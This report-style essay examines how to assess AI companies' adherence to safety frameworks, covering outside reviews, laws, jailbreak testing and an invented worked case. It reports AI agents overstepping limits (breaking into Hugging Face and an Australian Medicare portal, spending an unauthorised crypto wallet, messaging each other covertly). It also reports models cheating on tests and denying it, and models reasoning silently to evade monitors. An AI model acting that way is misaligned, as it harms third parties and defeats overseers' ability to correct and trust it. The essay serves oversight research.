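All of these reviews are closer to assessments of adequacy than of adherence, because the reviewers asked how dangerous the models were or what had gone wrong. None of them systematically covers whether Anthropic ran its tests on time or followed its rules for approving a release.

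### What METR found in Anthropic's survey

The review of automated research is still the best example of why access matters. In February, Anthropic had judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It based this mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy to settle the question. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold.

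METR saw the survey questions and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 1%. The wording of the questions might also have encouraged reassuring answers. For example, one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 had first given a different answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and wrote that these respondents had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressured them strongly, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It also learned that one of the five had never directly said the model fell short. Anthropic had counted that person's missing answer as a no.

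METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported that conclusion, and by then the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. But it judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. When it published the review in May, METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the original report alone.

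A rating of the framework's text would have missed these problems. Checking whether Anthropic had made the required determination would have missed them too, because it had made one, based on a poor survey. An adherence review should therefore examine the quality of the work behind a decision, at least where a framework promises a proper assessment.

The review also came too late to influence the release. METR began on 6 March and sent Anthropic its final versions on 27 April, months after the model went on sale. The review could still affect later decisions, and METR expected Anthropic to correct its account of the survey. METR also recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an answer option for probabilities below 1%.

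### Who pays and who controls publication

METR is funded by donations, and its founder, Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier AI companies for running evaluations. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR was not paid for that investigation either. The companies do give METR free access to their models. METR therefore has less financial reason than a hired auditor to please the companies it reviews, but it still depends on them for access.

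This dependence has affected METR's work. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the automated research case. It didn't, and it made no redactions, but METR wants to limit companies to redactions in future. In the assessment of the four companies, METR gave the companies no right to approve the public report. But any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it, so the company with the most to hide could have been left out without readers knowing.

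METR is unusually frank about the remaining pressures. It says it let some redactions pass to protect its relationships with the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Omitting weak claims is good practice, but an assessor that avoids comparisons cannot help readers learn which company is keeping its promises.

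Anthropic's policy has stricter rules for outside reviews of its risk reports. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and they may publish criticism if they do not reveal confidential information. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the reviewers. But a review is compulsory only if two conditions are met: the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, and the public version leaves out information needed to judge the risk. GovAI calls the first condition a very high bar.

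According to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request a review itself since April 2026. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August risk report.

### Assessors working inside OpenAI

OpenAI has tried a longer arrangement. On 16 November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work inside the company. The announcement includes rules on talking to employees, conflicts of interest, settling disputes and publishing results.

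Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo staff to spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them. Apollo Research plans to look at training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because readers can then judge whether a finding of no problems rests on enough evidence.

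The programme disappointed many researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that it had not met Altman's pledge.

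A dispute over the assessment's scope followed within three weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Alex Meinke, Apollo Research's head of research, had complained that OpenAI was limiting the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but they know about the disagreement because an assessor spoke publicly. A future agreement should list the models, stages of development and records that assessors may examine, so that readers can compare the access promised with the access given.

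METR has proposed going further after serious incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, it wants independent researchers to lead or review these investigations, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Six days on site may be enough to reconstruct what happened, but finding out why a model behaved as it did could require experiments that take much longer.

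### What staff can tell an assessor

Staff know things that documents do not record, such as whether a test was rushed or managers ignored a warning. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not raised with senior management. But employees may stay silent because they fear retaliation, have signed confidentiality agreements, or expect to profit from a successful release. Reviewers can offer private interviews, and companies can explain in writing what staff may share.

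Anthropic's policy lets employees report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. The board receives a summary of these reports every quarter. An assessor could compare that summary with the original reports, and ask a random sample of staff whether they know how to report a possible breach and would feel safe doing so.

This question became more pressing in early October 2026, when it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact there.

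The two sides give very different accounts. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, OpenAI said its investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain what each person had done. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR.

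Korbak said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press or dealing improperly with METR.

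Nobody outside OpenAI can settle this from the public statements. A company has to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and it would probably give assessors less access if it couldn't. But the dismissals could make other staff less candid even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who saw a security guard escort METR's main contact out, without a public explanation, might reasonably decide to tell the next assessor as little as possible.

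The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict outside assessors. OpenAI did not end its work with METR, which was among the four groups it named in November. Apollo Research's complaint suggests that the worry about restrictions was more realistic, though there is no evidence that the dismissals caused that dispute.

Before any interviews, an assessor could reduce the damage by agreeing with the company on what staff may disclose and to whom. The assessor might also lose its best source without knowing why, so the company should have to tell the assessor if it dismisses or reassigns someone who has helped with the review, and let the assessor speak to that person afterwards.

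### What the law requires

Under California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice, the largest developers are expected to write a safety framework and follow it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that made it similar to California's law, and it was due to take effect in 2027. None of the three requires a company to hire an outsider to check that it follows its framework.

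| | Framework | Adherence | Outside review | Proof of results | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Required, and public | Required | Not required, but companies must describe how they use outsiders | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Required, and public | Required | Not required | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
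| EU code | Required of signatories, who send it to the regulator | Required; companies assess their own | Outside tests of models, with exceptions | Not required, but companies must justify accepting the remaining risk | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's requirement on involving outsiders is about as weak as the Seoul commitments' "if at all" wording. But the law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a company is following its framework, and it protects certain employees who report serious dangers. A company therefore takes a legal risk if it falsely claims in public to have kept its promises.

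The EU code goes furthest towards regular checks. At least once a year, signatories have to assess their own adherence, including any failures and the reasons for them, and send the assessment to the European Commission's AI Office. The code is voluntary, so the fines are for breaking the AI Act itself. A company can also try to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

An assessor also has to know which document the law covers. Anthropic says in its policy that it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. A company could therefore break a promise in its best-known safety policy without breaking the law.

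Any law that punishes broken promises without setting a minimum standard gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals rather than hard commitments, and Zvi Mowshowitz has wondered whether it did so to avoid violating SB 53 or the RAISE Act. That is speculation, and there are good reasons to keep ambitious research goals flexible.

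The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. A federal testing centre also has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. These tests may show what a model can do, but they do not check whether its developer follows its own safety framework.

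In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier AI companies, and would let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape regulation to suit themselves.

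The charge has some merit, because large companies can absorb the cost of inspections more easily than small ones. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs are the same however narrow the review is, and that smaller developers may not be able to afford them. Lawmakers could limit this problem by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size, as California does. They could also have a public body appoint the evaluators and decide what they can access, which would give Anthropic and its rivals less influence over their inspections than they have under the present voluntary agreements.

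## Tests and incidents as evidence that a framework works

Checking that a company keeps its promises doesn't show whether those promises make a catastrophe less likely. Nobody has yet traced a catastrophe to a frontier model, but that is only weak evidence that the promises work, so assessors also have to look at more frequent events, such as attacks on safeguards and smaller incidents.

### How little a clean record proves

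In its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose each company has the same chance *p* of causing such harm in any year, independent of other companies and other years. The chance of *n* company-years without such harm is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p*, the highest rate that a clean record leaves reasonably plausible, is the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3/*n*.

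Twelve companies over two years make 24 company-years, so the upper bound is 3/24, or 12.5% a year for each company. At that rate, the chance that at least one of the twelve would cause a catastrophe in a given year is about 80%. Few people think the danger is that great, but the clean record alone cannot rule out any lower rate. Twelve companies would need 25 clean years to lower the bound to 1%, and 250 to lower it to 0.1%.

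The real evidence is weaker still, because the calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, but models keep improving. A year without incidents with a model that could not have helped anyone build a weapon is no guide to the next year with a model that could. If only the models from the last six months resemble the next ones, *n* falls to six and the upper bound rises to about 39%. (This figure uses the full formula because the 3/*n* shortcut is too rough for such small numbers.) The companies are also not independent, since they use similar safeguards and face the same attackers.

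A clean record also barely distinguishes a good framework from a useless one. Suppose frameworks cut each company's yearly risk of an incident from 2% to 1%. The chance of 24 clean company-years would be 79% with the frameworks and 62% without them, so a clean record is the likely result either way.

### Attacks on safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025, according to its trends report. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. In one example from a December 2025 British government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. The testers could still get past every system's protections,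 which varied between companies.

Tests in which outsiders attack a safeguard are better evidence about it than the company's own description. But if the earlier model took ten minutes to break, a 40-fold improvement means the newer one took less than seven hours. That might stop someone acting on impulse, but probably not a determined group with a few weeks to spare. One skilled person can also share a method with many unskilled people, at least until the company blocks it.

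AISI works with the companies to strengthen their safeguards, so the companies may know when it is testing. Running some tests unannounced, through ordinary customer accounts, would show whether the public gets the same protection, much as the undercover emails showed how company formation firms treat ordinary customers.

OpenAI tested some of its safeguards after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had run without many of the protections that customers' versions have. The company recreated the tests and found that the usual ChatGPT instructions and software could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more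 than a day before the break-in.

Comparing a model's behaviour with and without a safeguard is a good way to measure what the safeguard does. But in this case, OpenAI already knew what had gone wrong and had used that knowledge to improve its monitoring, so the system might do worse against new kinds of misbehaviour.

### A trial with 153 novices

Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get dangerous help from a model, but not how much that help would improve someone's laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this second question with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned about half to use the internet alone and the rest to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour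 sessions over eight weeks to attempt, without human guidance, five tasks that together represented making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before failing. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

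AI may still have given useful help. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial provides evidence about the threat rather than about any company's framework, because the models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. If the models gave novices little help even without these filters, that can't be credited to a framework. The result could help a company decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold, but it doesn't perfectly match OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, because OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while the trial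 compared it with the internet in 2025.

To test a safeguard, researchers could add a third group that used the same models with the filters on. The trial would need many more people, roughly 430 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the completion rate from 10% to 5%. Counting the steps each person completed would probably require fewer people, since most participants made some progress even if they never finished.

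### Nineteen incidents at OpenAI

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) reported that most took place in May or June but that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, an internal model got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, a model being tested spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it. In both cases the model's written reasoning included doubts about whether it should go ahead.

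The breach of an Australian Medicare portal is unusually well documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website for Medicare statistics and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, the company emailed the agency responsible for the website, using an address for security tips from the public.

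OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The agency's staff did not see the email until the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived, so the government caused some of the later delay. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that patient records or personal information had been accessed. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed "at this stage", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

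None of these incidents came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so they do not show that its framework failed to prevent a catastrophe. But a more capable model could do far more damage through the same gaps. For each incident, an assessor can ask whether the framework required a safeguard that might have stopped it.

| Incident | Should the framework have caught it? |
|---|---|
| Hospital data, cryptocurrency wallet and Medicare portal, June | Not clearly. Most of its safeguards apply before release, or during development once a model reaches the Critical level. These agents were running inside OpenAI |
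| Hugging Face, July | Possibly. The framework calls for protection against misaligned models in large-scale internal use at the High level, but it is unclear whether that includes test runs |
| Automated grader that tried to upload fraudulent reports, 6 October | Not clearly, for the same reason as the June cases, but OpenAI had by then announced wider monitoring of internal tests |

The answers point mainly to a gap in what the framework covered. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not monitored all the training and other work in which models used tools, and that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. A careful reader could have seen part of the problem earlier. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models used inside the company, but objected that its sections on safeguards generally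 did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

Better wording would not have fixed every problem. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this behavior was, so the company restarted its cybersecurity tests before it understood the danger.

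AISI had a similar failure. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that during one of its cybersecurity tests, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI paused its riskiest tests and tightened its controls. It has no product to sell, so commercial pressure cannot be the only reason for such incidents. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development.

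### More incidents or better reporting

A rise in published incidents may mean that agents are behaving worse or that companies are reporting more, just as a rise in laundering cases may mean more crime or better policing. OpenAI, for example, changed its reporting after outside researchers revealed in early September 2026 that its agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that the company admitted not having disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behaviour. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenAI published the first six cases under those rules later that month.

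Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list connected with METR's assessment of four AI companies in early 2026, included 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts depended mostly on what each company chose to publish, so it would be unfair to infer that Anthropic's agents were seven times as dangerous. According to the list, companies may also have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

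Estimates of a known incident's size can depend on who investigates it. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that METR found about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. But nearly all the data that METR and Redwood Research analysed came from 7 to 13 July. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover the unauthorised messages that agents had exchanged in training since May, or the attacks on OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

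Delays in detecting and responding to incidents are easier to interpret than the number of incidents. A company that publishes more cases but finds each one within hours has probably improved its monitoring. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the work if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. An assessor could compare these targets with the times in the company's logs.

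The grader incident of 6 October looks encouraging by this measure, since OpenAI disclosed it within ten days. But an October incident that OpenAI takes three months to discover would not have appeared yet. The fairest comparison would give OpenAI the same amount of time to find incidents from each month.

### Models that are harder to monitor

All of these measures depend on someone noticing what a model did. Companies often use a second AI model as a monitor, which reads the first model's actions, its written reasoning or both. In May 2026, AISI published a report, based on 25 expert interviews, on how this kind of oversight could deteriorate, and introduced it in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* By December, AISI had test results. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring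 possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One of these properties is that models usually have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could, without writing out its reasoning, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. When a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it out, a monitor has less to read.

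This weakens some of the best evidence in OpenAI's favour. OpenAI found that monitoring would have given more than a day's warning of the attack at Hugging Face, but the models involved wrote about what they were doing. A later model might plan the same attack and write much less. Asking the model afterwards is no substitute for monitoring. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, but most would not admit it when asked.

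The number of reported incidents could therefore fall while the actual number rises. Suppose a company's monitors catch 80% of serious violations one year and find 20, so the actual number is about 25. If they catch only 40% the next year and find 12, the published figure has fallen, but the actual number has risen to about 30.

Assessors can correct for this only if they know how much a monitor misses. AISI checked its cheating monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds because it may miss some cases. AI companies could publish the results of similar checks alongside their incident figures. These checks would probably overstate how well a monitor works, since people can only test it on kinds of misbehaviour they already know how to recognise.

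### Outputs, intermediate results and outcomes

The distinction between outputs and outcomes in anti-money-laundering research also applies to AI safety frameworks, but AI companies need a category in between, because outcomes are mostly too rare or too well hidden to count, and a company can produce outputs without reducing any risk. This middle category, intermediate results, shows whether a safeguard does its immediate job.

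| Kind of measure | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Tests completed, safeguard reports written, share of model activity under monitoring, incidents published | A company can produce them all with weak safeguards |
| Intermediate results | Hours needed to bypass a safeguard, novices' progress with filters on and off, share of known violations that a monitor catches, time taken to find and report an incident | Results may not hold for the next model, and their link to catastrophe is uncertain |
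| Outcomes | Unauthorised access to other people's systems, losses to victims, severe harm | Companies may miss or hide smaller incidents, and severe harm is too rare to count |

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced Safeguards Reports, which are outputs. An internal group reads them before a model's release and judges how much risk remains. A finished report shows that staff set out an argument for the safeguards, but an outside attack is a better test of whether the argument is right. Monitoring can be an output or an intermediate result, depending on whether the assessor counts the work monitored or the violations caught. A company could monitor all of its internal work and still catch only half of the violations.

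The novice trial does not fit into the table because researchers ran it with the filters off. If they repeated it with a group whose models had the filters on, it would count as an intermediate result.

Incidents such as the Medicare breach are outcomes themselves, since an outside organisation had to deal with the consequences. As evidence about catastrophes, they are more like near misses in aviation. They can expose a fault that might later cause something much worse, but nobody knows how many such incidents occur for every catastrophe, or whether the two have the same causes. A model that gets into a government website while carrying out a task may need different safeguards from one that helps a terrorist.

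## A two-part assessment of an AI company's framework, with a worked case

The evaluations of countries suggest that an assessor should rate what a safety framework says separately from what the company's safeguards achieve. But companies differ from countries in several ways, some of which limit how much of FATF's method an assessor can borrow.

### How far the comparison holds

FATF measures every country against the same 40 Recommendations, so a country that passes a good ownership law has at least met a standard that someone else chose. Each AI company writes its own framework, and a company that keeps every promise in it may have promised very little. Separate ratings are therefore more important for companies.

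New laws supply part of a common standard. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the American think tank CSIS, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes for frontier AI and found four duties in all of them: write a framework, disclose it, assess the risks and reduce them. These duties determine which subjects a company must cover, but not how safe it has to be. Illinois, for example, will require large developers to describe the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but will let them choose the thresholds. The definition of "catastrophic" also varies. Illinois and California set the minimum at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and New York at 100, while *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* uses 10,000 deaths.

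AI catastrophes are rare, which weakens the comparison. Laundering happens every day, so FATF can ask a country to show convictions and seizures, but an AI assessor has to rely mostly on intermediate results, such as how long a safeguard withstands attack. FATF's advantage is smaller than it looks, since many of its effectiveness ratings cover what officials do, and researchers have not shown that its evaluations reduce crime. Still, an AI assessor should make clear that a "results" rating describes how well safeguards perform in tests and use, not how many catastrophes they have prevented.

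Smaller incidents could fill some of the gap if companies reported them reliably. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. One likely reason is the unclear scope of the legal duty. Illinois will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but defines them narrowly. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final version, such incidents mostly involve death, injury or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, so the Australian breach would probably not have qualified.

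AI companies also change much faster than countries' laws do. FATF's current cycle lasts six years, and a single evaluation can take 18 months, by which time an AI company may have replaced the model under review several times. The warning about outdated ratings therefore applies even more strongly to AI companies, but FATF's procedure is too slow to copy. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly (such as governance), extra reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of things that change constantly. Auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when an important assumption stopped being true.

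More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to FATF's standard, while only about a dozen AI companies have published frameworks. With so few companies, assessors cannot make most statistical comparisons, but they can study every company closely and get a second opinion.

Ratings of AI companies, however, have less force than FATF's ratings of countries. FATF can put a country on its grey list, and FinIntegrity reports that banks increasingly use evaluation results to judge a country's risk. Clients in a badly rated country may face extra checks or rejection, so local businesses have a reason to lobby their government to improve its controls, "or at least to improve its standing with the FATF". The consequences of a poor rating are less automatic for an AI company, so it has less reason to improve its safeguards, but also less reason to manipulate the rating.

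Legislators are also starting to add pressure. Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large frontier developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). From January 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the report. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

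The Illinois auditor has to assess the company's internal controls and report whether the company substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The engrossed bill does not require the auditor to determine whether the safeguards work. A company could therefore pass its audit with safeguards that fail under attack, much as a country can earn a good legal rating for a register that nobody checks.

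Other governments may require more or less than this. CSIS found that legislators had added outside evaluation to the California and New York bills and then removed it, in New York after fierce opposition. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, has "Independent Evaluation" in its full name, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the idea behind California's law as letting companies design their own practices while public bodies verify their claims, including that the practices work. It adds that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that would do the checking.

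### Eight rules for the assessment

The evidence on countries and companies supports these rules:

1. Publish one rating for the text and another for results, because Austria and Latvia had equally good legal ratings but passed on three and ten outcomes respectively.
2. Never average the two, since even the average of the United States' effectiveness ratings hid its failure on company ownership.
3. Re-rate both after a change. FATF's follow-up reports raised legal ratings and left effectiveness alone, as in the June 2021 report on Mexico that i-aml reproduces, so governments got credit for new laws first.
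4. Rate the company against a fixed outside standard as well as its own framework, because it can rewrite the framework. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft contained specific thresholds, which the final version dropped a month after the company released a model that exceeded the ones for cybersecurity.
5. Put the burden of proof on the company, as FATF does with countries, so that it can't protect its rating by keeping poor records.
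6. Include unannounced tests, because undercover requests for anonymous companies exposed failures that countries' ratings had barely predicted.
7. Label outputs as outputs, since supervisors can carry out every planned inspection without making laundering any harder.
8. Have two teams rate a sample of the same evidence, because FATF uses one team per country and nobody knows how often a second would agree.

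The two ratings should use different scales so that they are harder to average. The framework's text could receive a letter from A to F, as in GovAI's rubric, and its results could receive one of FATF's four grades, from low to high. A reader who sees "B" and "moderate" would have to make up numbers for both before combining them.

Adherence does not need a third grade, because the assessor can publish a list beside the results rating showing which promises the company kept, which it broke, and which the assessor could not determine. Readers can then see whether broken promises explain a poor result. Keeping a promise should not raise the results rating unless the promised measure also works.

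FATF's burden of proof needs one change, because its grades do not distinguish measures that failed from measures that have not been shown to work. An AI assessor could label the second group "not shown". Anyone who bases a decision on the rating should treat "not shown" as no better than "low". Otherwise, a company with bad test results would benefit from hiding them.

The outside standard should be public and stay the same from year to year, so that companies know what to aim for and readers can see whether companies are improving. The attacks used in a test should stay secret and change each time. If the assessor has to revise the standard, it should rate companies under both versions for one year, which would avoid the problem Singapore had in comparing its 2016 and 2026 results.

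### A promise about biological misuse

Alder is an invented AI company, with invented records and test results. Its framework covers models that could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. Alder promises that before releasing such a model, it will install filters that block dangerous requests and have outside specialists attack the filters for ten working days. Its safety committee must then read the specialists' report and approve the release. The head of safety can stop a release. Alder also promises to fix serious faults "as appropriate".

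The assessors grade the text of Alder's framework against a fixed standard with five parts: a measurable threshold, safeguards chosen in advance, outside testing, a named decision-maker, and a minimum level of performance for the safeguards. The framework has the first four. It sets no limit on how often the filters may fail and no minimum time they must withstand an attack, and the words "as appropriate" would let Alder release a model with known faults. The assessors give the text a B.

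**Adherence.** The assessors then compare the promises with Alder's internal records.

| Promise | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model against the threshold before release | Test log from 23 days before release | Kept |
| Have outsiders attack the filters for ten working days | Contract, and access logs covering all ten days | Kept |
| Have the committee read the report and approve the release | Minutes from four days before release, and interviews with two members | Kept |
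| Fix serious faults "as appropriate" | The report lists three faults, and Alder fixed two | Impossible to tell |

Alder would probably do well in an audit that covered only adherence. The one doubtful finding comes from the wording of its framework, and nothing in the records suggests that staff skipped a step.

**Results.** The outside specialists mostly made direct requests for dangerous information, and Alder's filters refused 97% of them. Alder published that figure when it released the model. The assessors run their own test without warning Alder, using 20 ordinary customer accounts. They make 100 direct requests and 100 that hide their purpose, and ask biologists to judge the answers.

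| Result | Direct requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 98 | 41 |
| Answered, but with no substantial help | 2 | 36 |
| Answered with substantial help | 0 | 23 |

The filters work well against people who openly state what they want, but someone planning an attack has good reason to disguise a request. With 100 attempts, the plausible range for the 23% figure is about 16% to 32%, so the result is imprecise but clearly bad.

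A determined user can also try again. If each disguised request independently had a 23% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.77⁵, or about 73%. Real attempts are not independent, because a trick that fails once may keep failing. Alder could also close the account of someone who keeps trying, but during the test it suspends only three of the 20 accounts, the first after nine days.

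These figures measure the filters, not the chance that somebody makes a weapon. The trial with 153 novices found that mid-2025 models, even without filters, gave no clear benefit on its core laboratory tasks. Alder's model is more capable, and the assessors would need a separate trial to find out how much its answers help in practice.

The assessors rate the results moderate because the filters stop direct requests but need major improvements against disguised ones. A second team studies the same file and also gives the text a B, but rates the results low. It argues that filters have little value if they stop only people who make no effort to get round them. The assessors publish both their "moderate" rating and the second team's view so that readers can see how close the decision was.

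Each rating would change for different reasons.

| Event | Text rating | Results rating |
|---|---|---|
| Alder adds a minimum performance level and a firm duty to fix faults | Rises to A | No change |
| Alder improves its filters, and a new unannounced test finds that disguised requests rarely succeed | No change | Rises to substantial |
| Alder removes the outside attack from its framework | Falls | No change until the next test |
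| Someone publishes a reliable way round the filters, and Alder leaves it open for weeks | No change | Falls to low |
| Alder releases a more capable model | No change | Lapses until the assessors test the new model |

### How a combined score would hide the problem

Suppose the assessors turned both ratings into percentages and averaged them. If A is 100% and F is 0%, with equal steps between the six grades, a B is worth 80%. On the four-grade results scale, "moderate" is worth 33%. Alder's average would be 57%.

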